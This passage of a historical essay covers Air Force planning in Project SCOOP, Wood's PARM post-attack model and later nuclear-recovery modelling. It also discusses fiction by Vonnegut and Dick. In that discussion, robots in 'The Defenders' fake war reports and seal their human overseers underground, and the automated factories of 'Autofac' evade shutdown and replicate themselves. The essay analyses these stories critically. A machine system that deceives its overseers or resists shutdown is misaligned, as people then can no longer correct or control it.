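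For plans of this size, the project gave up on finding the best one. It used triangular models, which are series of equations that can be solved in order because each needs only figures already worked out. Suppose a war plan calls for 1,000 bomber sorties in March. At 20 tons of fuel each, they need 20,000 tons. If the Air Force expects to lose one crew in every fifty sorties, it needs 20 new crews. If one trainee crew in five fails the course, 25 must start, and if the course lasts six months, they must start in September. A machine or a clerk can complete the calculation in a single pass through the equations.

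Klein notes in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies* that this procedure copied the way orders came down through the Air Force. Headquarters set the figure at the top, and the model was used to calculate the monthly bombs, fuel, ammunition, spare parts and personnel from it. A triangular model has no objective and no alternatives to compare, so it only calculates requirements. If the plan needs more fuel than is available, people have to decide what to cut.

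The arithmetic is easy because no step in the chain feeds back into an earlier one, an assumption that fits an air force better than an economy. In the earlier two-industry table, steel and transport each need the other, so a strictly triangular model has to leave out one of those links. Leaving out the steel that transport uses gives a required steel output of about 67 units instead of the true 84. A planner can add the missing steel and run the chain again, several times if necessary, but each run takes time.

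The most ambitious part of SCOOP was therefore much less automatic than its name suggested. On most of the large plans, the computer could not compare decisions, let alone make them. Klein told her college that military needs created "an eagerness to let computers take over the decision-making process", and that eagerness may well have existed.

### A model of the American economy

Even if the Air Force planned its own needs perfectly, it could still ask for more than industry could make, as the services had in 1942. SCOOP's plan for a third world war therefore had to cover industry too. In Klein's account, the staff began with a war plan based on guidance from the top of the Defense Department, then modelled the Air Force activities that would carry it out and the items those activities would use up. Finally, they used input-output tables of the whole American economy to calculate what producing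 those items would require.

The mathematician Philip Wolfe, who joined the project in 1951, remembered asking a colleague what he was working on. The colleague said he was too busy to talk and explained, "I'm making a detailed model of the American economy."

Planners cannot predict from a table of industries how an individual firm will respond to a surge in war orders. In 1949 SCOOP and the Bureau of the Budget gave the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh a three-year grant to study how firms plan their production and how to connect that planning to a wartime system. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, working with an engineer from a Gulf Oil refinery, applied linear programming to blending aviation fuel. At first they needed a professional mathematician at every stage, because the simplex method could get stuck when several limits met at the same corner. Charnes found a general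 remedy, and the calculation became a routine that others could follow.

Herbert Simon and Charles Holt, also at Carnegie, doubted that forecasting and optimising was the right approach. They wrote scheduling rules for a truck assembly plant using the theory of automatic control, in which a device such as a thermostat measures an error and corrects it without predicting anything. Simon thought that a system that could adjust quickly often dealt with uncertainty better than one that predicted the future and then computed the best response.

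That is a serious objection to SCOOP's whole design, because its purpose was to plan for war. An enemy will try to make the forecast wrong, so the best plan for an expected war may be a poor one for the war that comes. Factories that follow simple adjustment rules also depend less on a central office that a bomb might destroy. But such rules cannot settle whether scarce copper should go to radar sets or shell cases, and somebody still has to make that choice for the whole country.

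### Why the money stopped

Leontief's research had grown quickly on government money. The Harvard Crimson's 1952 profile *Wassily Leontief* says that he was almost alone in predicting the 1947 steel shortage two years in advance, and that a line of agencies, led by the Air Force, then wanted to sponsor him. He estimated that universities and government bureaus were spending about $1.5 million a year on such work, about $70,000 of it at Harvard.

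By then the Air Force's methods and Leontief's had grown close, so opponents of one were likely to oppose the other. Norton (1955), in *Research Required for the Application of Interindustry Economics*, used the term "interindustry economics" for the research that began with Leontief's tables, including suitable adaptations of Air Force machine programming.

By 1952 some critics feared that the work would encourage central planning, and the Crimson noticed that sympathetic writers carefully avoided the phrase. Someone at Harvard asked, "What else can you use it for?" One answer was forecasting, as the steel shortage had shown. But the connection to central planning was real, because SCOOP was building its model to plan a national mobilisation. Barna (1954), in *Activity Analysis of Production and Allocation*, a review of papers from the first conference on linear programming, described their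 subject as fitting together the activities of a large undertaking, "in the extreme case the economy as a whole".

In 1953 Charles Wilson, a former president of General Motors, became Dwight Eisenhower's Secretary of Defense. Klein writes that Wilson carried out the new president's large cuts to the defence budget and got rid of any programme that "smacked of planning the US economy". Project SCOOP was one of them. Its parent office, the Planning Research Division, quickly renamed itself the Computation Division. Defence funding for the Bureau of Labor Statistics' tables ended the same year.

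Gass and Assad (2011), in *History of Operations Research*, give a later end, saying that the project was starting to wind down by 1955. The two dates may refer to different events, since Wilson could have cancelled the project and its economic model in 1953 while some of the staff continued Air Force scheduling under the division's new name. The UNIVAC certainly stayed in use. Dantzig had left in June 1952 for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked largely for the Air Force, so his departure had nothing to do with Wilson.

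Fear of central planning and the wish to save money both contributed to the cuts, but fear of central planning explains more. The savings were trivial beside a defence budget of tens of billions of dollars. Tight budgets had also been an argument for SCOOP, because it offered better managerial controls. An Air Force historian whom Klein quotes wrote that in 1953 resistance to military spending was forcing the service to pay more attention to such controls.

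The government dropped the tables of the national economy, but the same mathematics prospered elsewhere. The Carnegie studies of planning inside firms moved to the Navy, which continued to fund them. Oil companies took up linear programming from about 1952, and Dantzig recalls that commercial uses soon overtook the military ones. This pattern fits a dislike of national planning much better than it fits doubts about the method. It is not proof, because the tables were also slow and laborious to compile, and an official with no political objection might have thought them poor value.

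The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich published a monograph on much the same problem in 1939. The Soviet Union neglected it even though it accepted central planning, and by Dantzig's account the reasons were ideological there too.

The American break did not last. Kohli dates a second partnership between Leontief and the Bureau of Labor Statistics to 1961. Wood also returned to modelling the whole economy in PARM, this time assuming that the country had already been bombed.

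## Stories of war industry that runs without people

Charles Wilson could end Project SCOOP's model of the American economy by cutting its budget. In a novel by Kurt Vonnegut and two short stories by Philip K. Dick, all from the same few years, people have handed wartime production, or the war itself, to machines and cannot take back control so easily. All three suggest that automation adopted for an emergency will outlast it, but they give different reasons, some much better than others.

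### How EPICAC came to run the peace

Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952) takes place in Ilium, a factory town in New York State, ten years after a war. While the workers were away fighting, managers and engineers learned to run the factories almost without them. One of those engineers, the hero Paul Proteus, helped record the movements of a skilled machinist, Rudy Hertz, on a loop of magnetic tape. The tape now runs fifty lathes without operators.

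Vonnegut knew people like Paul from writing publicity for General Electric in Schenectady after the Second World War. The Moon Traveller Herald (2024) says he was also well aware of cybernetics. The novel's first chapter mentions Norbert Wiener.

During the war the country also put its factories under a National Manufacturing Council, set up similar councils for transport, raw materials, food and communications, and gave Paul's father authority over them all. Bernard Baruch had wanted much the same after the First World War. In the novel, the councils cut so much waste and duplication that the country kept them after the war. Private companies still own the factories, and the government taxes the machines to support the people they replaced.

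EPICAC, a computer in Carlsbad Caverns, does the planning. The first version planned the war, and could compare high explosives with atomic bombs while allowing for the supply of each, the labour available to make them, likely aircraft losses, and the cigarettes and chocolate bars needed for morale. Project SCOOP's staff worked on similar problems, but this one was far too big for their computer. By the time the novel is set, engineers have enlarged the machine into EPICAC XIV, which fills thirty-one chambers and sets the output and price of everything from turbines to door knobs. It also determines how many engineers and civil servants the country needs, what test scores they must have, and how many of the remaining people the government can support as soldiers or road-menders.

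Vonnegut shows how one of these decisions reaches the factory floor. A group of welding machines in Ilium is set to make refrigerator backs for three more days. The machines will then stop until headquarters sends Paul new orders. He will pass them to his deputy, who will set the controls for as many backs as EPICAC calculates the economy can absorb. Several people have to carry out EPICAC's orders, and any of them could refuse, but none does. The President only reads speeches. A national board shares the planning with EPICAC, but Vonnegut never shows whether it can overrule the machine.

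Engineers and managers set EPICAC's objective, and their "national holy trinity" is efficiency, economy and quality. People also supply its information, which is limited to what they can measure. Meters cover three walls of Paul's outer office, and a red light comes on when a group of machines turns out too many rejects. In an after-dinner speech, Paul regrets that he knows of no unit for measuring the boredom that factory workers used to feel. Baer, the division's chief engineer, replies that you can certainly measure rejects in dollars.

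EPICAC's plans cannot account for what work was worth to the people who lost it, because nobody has given the machine a figure for that. A visiting Shah notices this omission immediately. When a State Department guide offers to modernise his country, he first wants someone to ask EPICAC what people are for. SCOOP's planners had the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since their method could find the best mix of food and ammunition only after somebody had assigned a value to each.

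Production does not always follow sales. Vending machines all over the country offer Orange-O, a drink that only the national director of industry can stomach. The collectors who empty the coin boxes find only stale Orange-O. A computer that set output by demand would have stopped production, so someone senior can apparently still override it, though only to please the director.

### The revolt in Ilium

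Just after the war, workers rioted and smashed machines to try to stop the system, and the government jailed thousands of them under antisabotage laws. Ten years later, only police and plant guards carry weapons at home, and soldiers get theirs when they land overseas. The people who understand the machines owe their rank to them. Paul decides that government and machinery are so entangled that nobody can attack one without damaging the other.

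A rebel group called the Ghost Shirt Society kidnaps Paul and sends out a letter in his name. The letter says that machines and organisation did win the war, but that the same methods cannot give people good lives in peacetime. It proposes that people take back control of machines, and that the country consider the effects of each new technique before adopting it. The authorities classify the letter as top secret and do not reply. Baer reads it, clears out his desk and leaves.

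Baer's resignation suggests that engineers quitting together would be a better strategy than the armed rising the rebels plan. The factories need constant attention. Lathe group three is wearing out, and the night before the novel opens, a mouse gnawed through a control wire and stopped three buildings. If enough engineers had followed Baer, the system would probably have run down within months, but most of them don't want to leave.

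The rebels want to seize the factories intact, replace the automatic controls with people, and decide calmly which machines to keep. They take Ilium, Salt Lake City and Oakland but fail in Pittsburgh, Chicago and New York. A plan to destroy EPICAC with nitroglycerine in Coca-Cola bottles also fails, because the volunteers are too excitable to handle the explosive. In Ilium the crowd wrecks everything, including the bakery and the sewage works. The authorities then threaten to cut the town off for six months unless it hands over the leaders of the revolt.

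The next morning Paul finds a happy crowd at the railway station. Two men are repairing a broken Orange-O machine, and everyone is queuing to drink from it. A boy is searching the wreckage for a small motor to finish a drum-playing gadget. Paul and the other leaders give themselves up.

At the end of Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano*, people begin repairing the wrecked machines without being ordered to, because they enjoy the work, as Paul Proteus enjoyed recording the machinist Rudy Hertz's movements. This is a shrewd explanation of why machines keep coming back, but it doesn't explain EPICAC, the central computer, because people can enjoy mending a vending machine without wanting a computer to decide who may go to college.

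The war may not be essential to the story. Hietala (2022), in *Satire in Postmodern American Narratives*, reads the novel alongside two of Vonnegut's later ones as a satire on alienation under late capitalism. The rebels' letter fits that reading, since in it they complain that machines replace people wherever doing so is economical. On this view, Ilium's factories would have automated anyway, and the war only sped this up and provided a patriotic excuse.

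### Robots that report a war

In Dick's *The Defenders* (1953), people still make the weapons. Americans and Russians have lived underground for eight years, supplying robots called leadys, which they believe are fighting on a radioactive surface. In fact the leadys stopped fighting as soon as the people had gone below. They were designed to carry on the war, but first they analysed its purpose. They found none, except perhaps to direct outwards a hatred that might otherwise tear each society apart, so they decided to let people exhaust that hatred on an imaginary war. They destroy the weapons as they arrive, and they build models of ruined cities, photograph them and send the pictures down as news.

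In this story, the mobilisation continues after the war has ended because everything the planners know about the war comes from the machines. Whole staffs of leadys keep the films, photographs, air samples and damaged equipment consistent, so checking one report against another would never expose the lie. Franks, an American security officer, discovers it by taking his own measurement. He has a leady disabled for a moment while soldiers run a radiation counter over it, and they find that it isn't radioactive, even though it has come straight from the surface.

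Franks plans an expedition to the surface. A news bulletin then announces an enormous Soviet attack and orders everyone to the factories, but he guesses that the bulletin is false and goes anyway. The leadys cannot injure human beings, so when they try to force his party back underground, his soldiers shoot several of them at little risk. But the rule against injury doesn't forbid lying to people or sealing them in. While Franks admires the sunrise over an undamaged valley, the leadys melt the tunnel shut behind him, as they did behind a Soviet party some months earlier. The people below will need many months to dig out.

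Dick treats this as a happy ending, but it is awkward for anyone who thinks people should always be able to overrule their machines. When Franks learns the truth, he first wants to use it against the Russians, who he thinks are still deceived, and with a working tunnel he would have restarted the war. But the ending is happy only if the leadys' theory of history is right. If it were wrong, nobody below could find out or correct it, and people in two nations have already worked for eight years making weapons that are scrapped.

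The officials' dependence on one source for their picture of the war is believable, but robots built in a hurry for combat seem unlikely to develop the same philosophy of history as the enemy's robots. Machines careful enough to fake the ruins of San Francisco are also unlikely to forget twice to contaminate a leady before sending it down for questioning. Mystery File (2023) notes that Dick reused the story in his novel *The Penultimate Truth* (1964). In the novel, a human elite on the surface keeps up the lie, which is more plausible because it requires only people who benefit from the emergency.

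### A shutdown rule that never applies

Dick's most careful account of how such a system works is *Autofac* (1955). Early in a global war, an Institute of Applied Cybernetics set up a worldwide network of automatic factories to keep people supplied, and gave it first claim on raw materials. The Institute kept sole control of the network, and the fighting destroyed the knowledge of how to send it instructions. The war is now over, but driverless trucks still bring food, clothing and medicine to the settlements, while the factories mine what is left of the planet's minerals.

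The network's trucks can sense what happens to a delivery, and its machines sample each district to estimate what people need. Settlers can place orders and report faulty goods, but they have no way to report that the war has ended and that they want control of the factories back.

The designers did set the network to shut down when its output merely duplicates what people outside it are producing. If a settlement needs 100 litres of milk a day and the network delivers 100, the settlers would have to make another 100 litres that nobody needs to meet this condition. There are no cows left, and the network has all the equipment for making synthetic milk. It is also using up the minerals the settlers could use to build their own equipment, so the condition gets harder to meet every year.

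This mistake is believable because the rule makes sense in wartime, when it keeps the factories from cutting off a town's food before anyone else can supply it. The designers seem to have assumed that ordinary industry would recover on its own alongside the network. A better rule would have required the factories to hand over some equipment first and then reduce deliveries as local production grew.

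### From pizzled milk to tungsten

O'Neill, a settler and the closest they have to an expert, has already broken through the Chicago factory's fence and stolen some of its data tapes, and the factory has since built a better fence. He is now working through a list of other ideas with Perine and Morrison, two men from Kansas City.

The men begin by smashing a delivery in front of the truck that brought it. The truck contacts the factory and unloads an identical set of goods. They try putting the cartons back on board, but the truck tips them off as fast as the men can lift them.

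Next they drink some of the milk and spit it out with a show of disgust. This gets them a form listing possible defects, such as "sour" or "cracked". O'Neill reasons that if they mark any of these, the factory will test the milk, find nothing wrong and ignore them. So they write in the space for further information that the milk is "thoroughly pizzled". "Pizzled" means nothing, so the factory cannot test for it and sends a talking machine to collect more data.

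O'Neill tells the machine that a product is pizzled when nobody needs it. The machine replies that its analysis shows a need for milk, and that its original instructions describe milk as essential to the human diet. He says the settlers would rather go without, which contradicts the instructions. He finally asks for the network to shut down, and the machine recites the condition about outside production. The network can record the settlers' refusal of the milk only as a fault in the product.

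Morrison attacks the machine with a steel pipe and the others join in. A repair team gathers up the pieces, and an identical machine comes through the door. It tells them that destroying network equipment harms human interests, because raw materials are dangerously low. O'Neill realises that the factories might fight over these materials.

The settlers work out which materials each factory lacks by studying their back orders, the goods the factories have failed to deliver. Detroit and Pittsburgh are both short of tungsten, so the settlers strip it from cutting tools, magnets and surgical instruments and pile it up at a point the same distance from both factories. Pittsburgh's carts arrive first and have nearly cleared the pile when a Detroit machine rams the leading cart. Both factories send reinforcements, then guns, and start to seek allies. A notice tells the settlements that the network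 has suspended all shipments.

This plan succeeds because the settlers don't have to make the network understand anything. They put tungsten where both factories will find it, and the factories follow their existing instructions. The plan also shows that the network has no body to divide scarce materials among its factories. When American agencies asked for more steel than there was in 1943, the War Production Board's Requirements Committee cut their claims. Each autofac factory has its own territory instead, which prevents conflict only until two neighbours run out of the same material. The network is hard to stop because it has no centre, but for the same reason it can't settle a dispute over tungsten.

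Thirteen months later the Kansas City factory is a burnt-out wreck, and the settlers are living on ragged wheat and travelling by horse and cart. O'Neill is no longer sure this is what they wanted. He climbs down into the ruins to salvage machinery and finds one sealed level still working. It is firing small metal capsules into the sky, and each capsule releases microscopic machines that begin to build a tiny copy of the factory.

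The writer Thomas Disch called the story one of the earliest ecological warnings in science fiction. Dick said in 1976 that he had instead been thinking about whether fully automated factories might develop a survival instinct like that of living things. He returned to the idea in an essay in Spora Studios' *Dick the android*, where he draws on Wiener to argue that the man-made environment is becoming "quasi-alive".

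Any system that plans ahead to deliver milk has a reason to repair itself and guard its supplies, because a wrecked factory cannot deliver milk. The machine in the story that scolds the settlers for breaking its predecessor gives this reason. The factories therefore don't need a survival instinct to protect themselves.

### What outlasts a real war

American experience after 1945 supports only part of the argument. The Controlled Materials Plan lapsed until the Korean War, and the Defense Department gave up modelling the whole economy in 1953, but the Air Force and the oil companies kept using linear programming. Machines and methods survived where they saved money or trouble, but central control over what the country made did not. Laws can also outlast an emergency, though they have no effect until officials use them. Vonnegut is therefore convincing about Rudy Hertz's tape but much less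 so about EPICAC, because it is hard to imagine American manufacturers letting a computer set the number of refrigerators they made for ten years after a victory.

Vonnegut's engineering in *Player Piano* is sounder than his politics, at least inside the factory. Paul reflects that nearly all the parts in his machines were familiar in the 1920s and that only the combination is new. In "Autofac", the complaint form, the lost instructions and the shutdown rule could occur in a real system, but factories that mine their own ore, repair all their own damage and scatter seeds could not have existed in 1955. The plot depends on these abilities, because the settlers could have waited for the autofacs to break down if they had needed spare parts and technicians, as the Ilium Works does.

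The Institute could have set the network's factories to stop after a few years unless somebody renewed their instructions. If the war had ended as its planners hoped, this would have spared the settlers their struggle. But if the war had killed everyone able to renew the instructions, the survivors would have lost their food supply. The settlers' condition after thirteen months without deliveries suggests what those survivors would have faced.

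## PARM, a computer model for managing the economy after a nuclear attack

The year after Dick published "Autofac", the Office of Defense Mobilization in Washington was planning a National Damage Assessment Center, where staff would use a computer to estimate which American factories, power stations and people would survive a nuclear attack. Marshall Wood, who had led Project SCOOP, later worked on a model for the centre called PARM. He wanted officials to use it to work out what a damaged country could still make and how to distribute it.

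### Counting the damage

The centre drew on the office's existing tapes of factories, power stations and population. According to Collier and Lakoff, the tapes also covered the makers of the most important weapons and their main parts, the main airfields and military depots, and the stockpile of strategic materials. For each imagined attack, the computer estimated damage, casualties and radioactive contamination.

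The simplest way to do such a calculation is to draw a circle round each explosion and count everything inside it as lost. *Nuclear Crash* (Sastry, Romm and Tsipis, 1987), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives figures for a 550-kiloton bomb. The blast would destroy most houses out to 3.6 miles, an area of about 40 square miles. But the heat could start fires out to about 6 miles, and Theodore Postol of Stanford argued that few people or buildings would survive inside that larger circle of about 100 square miles. Two analysts using the same tapes and the same bombs could therefore get very different death tolls, depending on which circle they drew.

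In 1959 a congressional subcommittee asked government experts what 263 bombs would do to 70 cities and 154 military bases. The Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization, which had replaced the Office of Defense Mobilization, estimated that the attack would kill 23 million Americans outright and fatally injure another 25.9 million, according to Time's *The Atom Facts of Attack*.

A toll like this does not show what the survivors could produce, a gap Arthur Flemming had admitted to Congress. To fill it, his office also planned to record on tape the supply chains for selected weapons and survival goods. In 1960 the Stanford Research Institute, a contract research organisation in California, finished such a study of one industry. Its analysts treated the country's oil pipelines, pumps, tanks and controls as a single network and asked how losing one part would affect the rest.

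The centre's successor, the National Resource Evaluation Center, did more than assess damage. Ptak (2015), a dealer in old science books, quotes from its software guide, which replaced an earlier *Glossary of Damage Assessment Programs*. Ptak lists the first three of the guide's eight sections as attack analysis, vulnerability analysis and damage assessment. Some of the programs in the guide were still in preparation.

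### How PARM worked

Wood developed PARM under a government contract at the National Planning Association, a private research group in Washington. Ptak (2011) describes an early working paper that Wood wrote with John Martin, and says the model was for Sperry Rand's UNIVAC Scientific computers. Ptak gives the full name as "Post-Attack Resource Management", but *PARM* (Wood, 1965) gives it as Program Analysis for Resource Management and presents the model as a general-purpose system for scheduling any large set of connected activities. Collier and Lakoff write that PARM covered thousands of linked activities, which together made up the whole American economy.

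An activity is anything that uses up some goods or services to provide others, such as rolling steel or moving coal by rail. As in Wood's Air Force work, a schedule sets how much of each activity to do and when. The timing matters because, for example, coal cannot cross a damaged bridge until engineers have repaired it.

Wood's procedure alternated between people and the machine, roughly as follows:

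1. Officials state what they want the economy to deliver, such as food for the survivors and fuel for the army.
2. The computer works out a schedule of activities that would deliver it, and compares what the schedule needs with what is available.
3. If the schedule needs more of something than there is, officials change their demands and the computer tries again.
4. Once the schedule is feasible, officials decide whether they can accept it. If they can't, they change their demands and go round again.

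The computer can test whether a schedule is feasible, for example by checking whether it needs more coal than is available. Wood considered the acceptability of a schedule subjective and left that judgement to people. He did not assume that anybody could define one objective for the whole system, although he included many optimising procedures of limited scope. Such a procedure could suitably find the cheapest routes for a fixed amount of coal, since nearly everyone would agree on what counts as better. People would agree less easily on whether the coal should heat houses or make steel.

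This was a large change from Project SCOOP. George Dantzig had thought it an advance to replace the commanders' ground rules with an explicit objective, but Wood returned much of that judgement to officials. He was probably right to do so, because nobody before a war could have reliably valued a ton of grain against a ton of artillery shells, and in a linear programme a slightly wrong value can remove one of them from the plan altogether.

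PARM therefore produced calculations and, for the smaller problems, advice. It issued no orders, and the officials in charge could refuse any schedule, but improving one would be harder. In a plan with thousands of activities, they would have to guess which demand to change, and they would have no overall score to show whether the next plan was better.

### Two plans for a bombed economy

A reader can follow this procedure by hand for the two-industry economy of steel and transport. Before the attack, it produces 84 units of steel and 52 of transport, and final users receive 60 units of the steel and 30 of the transport. Suppose an attack halves transport capacity to 26 units and leaves steel capacity at 84.

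Officials might begin by asking for the old deliveries. The computer calculates that these need 52 units of transport, twice what is left, so the plan is not feasible. The officials then halve both demands, to 30 units of steel and 15 of transport. This plan is feasible because it needs only 42 units of steel output and 26 of transport, but it leaves half the country's steel capacity idle.

Somebody is sure to object to the idle mills. The officials ask what final users could receive if both industries worked at full capacity, and the answer is 67.8 units of steel and 6.6 of transport. To check it, put the numbers back into the equations:

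0.1 × 84 + 0.3 × 26 + 67.8 = 8.4 + 7.8 + 67.8 = 84

0.2 × 84 + 0.1 × 26 + 6.6 = 16.8 + 2.6 + 6.6 = 26

| | Before the attack | Equal cuts | Steel first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel for final users | 60 | 30 | 67.8 |
| Transport for final users | 30 | 15 | 6.6 |
| Total steel output | 84 | 42 | 84 |
| Total transport output | 52 | 26 | 26 |

Under the steel-first plan, final users get more steel than they did before the attack. This is possible because providing them with a unit of transport takes 1.2 units of total transport output, while providing a unit of steel takes only about 0.27. When transport is the bottleneck, giving final users one less unit of transport frees enough to deliver 4.5 more units of steel.

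The input-output table does not show which of the two plans is better. If the army urgently needs tanks, officials may prefer the steel-first plan. But if "transport for final users" mostly means bringing food to people who have none, that plan leaves them with about a fifth of the transport they had, and many may starve while the steel mills keep running. Officials who found that unacceptable could require at least 10 units of transport, and the computer's plan would then include 52.5 units of steel.

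An overall objective has to weight steel against transport, and the best plan depends on the weights. If every unit of either product counts as 1, equal cuts score 45 and steel first scores 74.4, the highest score any plan can reach. If a unit of transport is worth more than 4.5 units of steel, the best plan gives final users about 21.7 units of transport and no steel. No fixed weights make equal cuts the single best plan, though at a weight of exactly 4.5 they tie for best with many other plans. Yet a committee might well choose equal cuts, because everybody would make the same sacrifice. In this small case, at least, Wood's doubts about an overall objective seem justified.

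Adding a second year makes the choice harder. Suppose every 2 units of steel used for locomotives and track add 1 unit of transport capacity the following year, and final users need 10 units of steel for other purposes. Equal cuts leave 20 units for rebuilding, which raises transport capacity to 36. Putting steel first leaves 57.8 units, which raises capacity to 54.9, more than before the attack. The harsher plan therefore restores the transport system in one year, if enough people survive that year to run it.

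In *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Winter (1963) insisted on looking beyond the first year. He examined what surviving resources and technology would allow, without predicting what would happen, and considered a way of using those resources satisfactory only if it could continue permanently. A country can feed itself for a year by eating its seed grain and wearing out its lorries. This plan is feasible on a schedule that covers only that year, so anyone using a model like PARM also had to choose a schedule long enough to show that the plan couldn't continue.

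### Why later models disagreed about recovery

Later modellers tried to forecast whether the economy would recover at all, and they got conflicting results. In 1973 the Stanford Research Institute, working for the US Army, used an input-output model with 15 sectors to study attacks of between 250 and 1,250 megatons, or 4 to 20 per cent of the Soviet arsenal. Sastry and colleagues report that the model predicted complete recovery within about fifteen years, whatever the size of the attack. In 1980 the consultants Pugh-Roberts Associates finished a different kind of model for the new Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). In that model, an attack much smaller than any the institute had studied made the economy collapse, and rebuilding took many decades.

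The 1973 analysts had largely assumed their result. They set out to produce "plausible postattack recovery schedules", and wrote that the steady recovery after the first two years was "built into the models". They thought this realistic because they expected the government to suppress disturbances with firm controls. Sastry and colleagues ask whether any government could coordinate an economy after 1,250 megatons. The institute's analysts warned that their figures were upper limits, so anyone who read them as a forecast shares the blame.

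One run of the 1973 model shows how much its assumptions mattered. After a 250-megaton attack on oil refineries, national output fell to 23.7 per cent of its pre-attack level in the first year and 21.8 per cent in the second, then rose to 61.4 per cent in the third and 93.7 per cent by the fifth. Output nearly tripled in the third year because the analysts had set the time for replacing lost capital at two years, so the refineries all returned to production at once. The model also could not handle transport bottlenecks, so builders could replace the refineries without first finding fuel to move the steel.

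Pugh-Roberts Associates used system dynamics, which models how a system changes step by step. The modeller lists stocks, such as fuel, workers and machinery, and writes rules for how fast each one rises or falls. Many of the rules describe decisions. For example, a factory manager who sees deliveries falling may cut production, and then suppliers receive fewer orders and cut production too. The computer repeatedly applies the rules and updates the stocks. Supply and demand don't have to balance at any step, so the simulated economy can stay out of balance for years or keep shrinking.

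Both models contained an input-output table, so the table does not explain the disagreement. Pugh-Roberts Associates' *Development of a dynamic model to evaluate economic recovery* (1980) describes hundreds of details that the consultants added around their table, including prices, wages, finance and the psychological responses of workers and planners. Their model ran in time steps of three weeks at most and, more important, used nonlinear equations.

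Suppose a coal mine produces 1,000 tonnes a week and burns 10 tonnes of diesel, all of it to keep the pumps running. In a linear model, half the coal takes half the diesel, so the mine could still produce 500 tonnes with 5 tonnes of diesel. In reality, it would flood and produce nothing. A damaged economy in a purely linear model is a smaller copy of a healthy one and can always start growing again, but with thresholds like the mine's pumps, some economies are too small to run.

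Energy production has many such thresholds, because it takes fuel to produce fuel. Sastry and colleagues quote an Indian industry official who saw a spiral starting in late 1979, as power cuts reduced coal mines' output and the coal shortage caused more power cuts. The case shows only that the mechanism is real, since India was not recovering from a nuclear war and its economy didn't collapse.

The consultants' model also had a serious fault, which Sastry and colleagues corrected. It combined petroleum, coal, gas, electricity and water supply into one energy sector. Petroleum made up 30 per cent of that sector's output, so if an attack destroyed all of it, every user in the model would lose 30 per cent of its energy. In reality, transport would lose about 97 per cent, because almost every vehicle ran on petroleum, while other industries would at first lose much less. In the corrected model,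 losing the refineries brought transport almost to a halt, and then every other industry as well.

They then looked for the smallest attack that would have this effect. Ninety warheads, about 0.75 per cent of the Soviet arsenal, could destroy 95 per cent of American refining capacity. Using 1 to 2 per cent of the arsenal against fuel supplies and a few other key industries could crash the economy, starving most of the population within months and leaving the survivors at a near-medieval standard of living for decades.

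Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of targets. The Stanford analysts designed their main attacks to destroy as much economic value as possible, whereas Sastry and colleagues targeted bottlenecks. But the economy in the Stanford model also recovered quickly from an attack on refineries, so more of the disagreement comes from the models than from the targets.

The later model is more believable, mainly because it could produce either recovery or collapse. A model in which collapse is impossible provides no evidence that a real economy would avoid it. Most of Sastry and colleagues' doubtful assumptions also favoured recovery. They left out fallout, assumed a cooperative workforce, and let the country rebuild its fuel and transport systems without taking investment from anything else. They also had to leave the psychological variables out of their main runs, because these had an unexpectedly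 strong effect on the results.

Nobody could test either model against a real nuclear attack. The later one reproduced American economic trends from the 1960s and 1970s fairly well, but those were years of peace. Sastry and colleagues relied heavily on expert opinion about how people make decisions, and they called their results "suggestive rather than definitive". Pugh-Roberts Associates had drawn a less bleak conclusion from the original version. They thought recovery would need extensive preparation, including special financial policies and, if possible, foreign trade. They also advised planners to aim for balance between sectors instead of saving as much as possible, which makes sense if, for example, the steel mills are intact but only half the transport is left.

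FEMA had many studies to choose from. An October 1979 review in The Black Vault's *Three Volume 1979 FEMA Study Economic Recovery Following Nuclear Attack* has an annotated bibliography of more than 100 works. The recommendations still pointed towards developing a "comprehensive but not cumbersome model".

Fromm and Movit (1980), in *Development of Analytical Systems for Evaluation of US Reconstitution and Recovery Programs*, thought that no single technique would be enough. They were writing for FEMA at the Stanford institute, by then called SRI International. They argued that after light damage, planners could rely on relationships they knew from peacetime. After heavy damage, planners would need models very different from peacetime behaviour, and the government would have to use direct controls such as rationing for some time. Like Wood, they separated the choice of goals from the question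 of what was feasible, and they found that choosing goals needed a new approach at every level of damage.

Their advice makes sense, but officials would have to know roughly how bad the damage was before they could choose a model for planning the response.

### Whether anyone could count what was left

All these calculations start from a list of what has survived. The resource centre could estimate one by subtracting the probable damage from the resources recorded on its pre-war tapes, but somebody would then have to check the estimate on the ground. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, concluded that after a large Soviet attack on military and economic targets, the surviving government probably could not carry out a national survey. People would fear that officials would confiscate any supplies they admitted to having.

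After an attack, people would have a reason to understate what they had. Hidden stocks are harder to correct for than the padded claims for metal that wartime agencies had made. The War Production Board could compare a claim for steel with the factory's past use, but a farmer's unreported grain might not appear in any record.

Buildings are easier to count than stocks, but they don't guarantee production. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that workers would need to live near a surviving factory and might refuse to without decent housing for their families. If it was unclear who owned the factory, nobody would have much reason to repair it. The tapes could list such a factory as usable capacity when it was producing nothing.

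Small errors of this kind can do a lot of harm. Suppose the officials in the steel and transport economy adopt the steel-first plan, and transport capacity turns out to be 24 units instead of 26. If they protect the steel deliveries, this 8 per cent shortfall reduces the transport that reaches final users by about a quarter, from 6.6 units to about 4.9.

The officials would also be short of time. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that essential goods other than medicines would probably not be desperately short at first, because far fewer people would be left to use them. But production would have to catch up with consumption and wear before the stocks ran out. Otherwise consumption would fall to match production, which would depress production further, and the country might end up in the economic equivalent of the Middle Ages. The Office did not use a computer model, but Sastry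 and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion with one.

Officials could have tried to get honest figures by promising not to take the supplies people declared, but then they could not have included those supplies in a plan. They could have offered to buy the supplies instead, but survivors would have needed money they trusted, which the Office of Technology Assessment thought would not be easy to establish.

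## Who would have run the American economy after an attack

Officials would have needed legal authority to seize survivors' supplies or buy them at a fixed price, and Congress had let much of that authority expire in 1953. Planners therefore drafted the missing laws and orders and kept them ready for use after an attack. President Eisenhower also secretly chose some of the people who would carry them out.

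### The powers that lapsed

The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally had seven titles, or groups of powers. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress renewed only three of them in 1953. Title I lets the president make firms accept government contracts and fill them first. Title III lets the government lend, buy and subsidise to expand the supply of essential goods. Title VII contains general provisions. The four titles that lapsed had let the president requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labour disputes, and control consumer and property loans.

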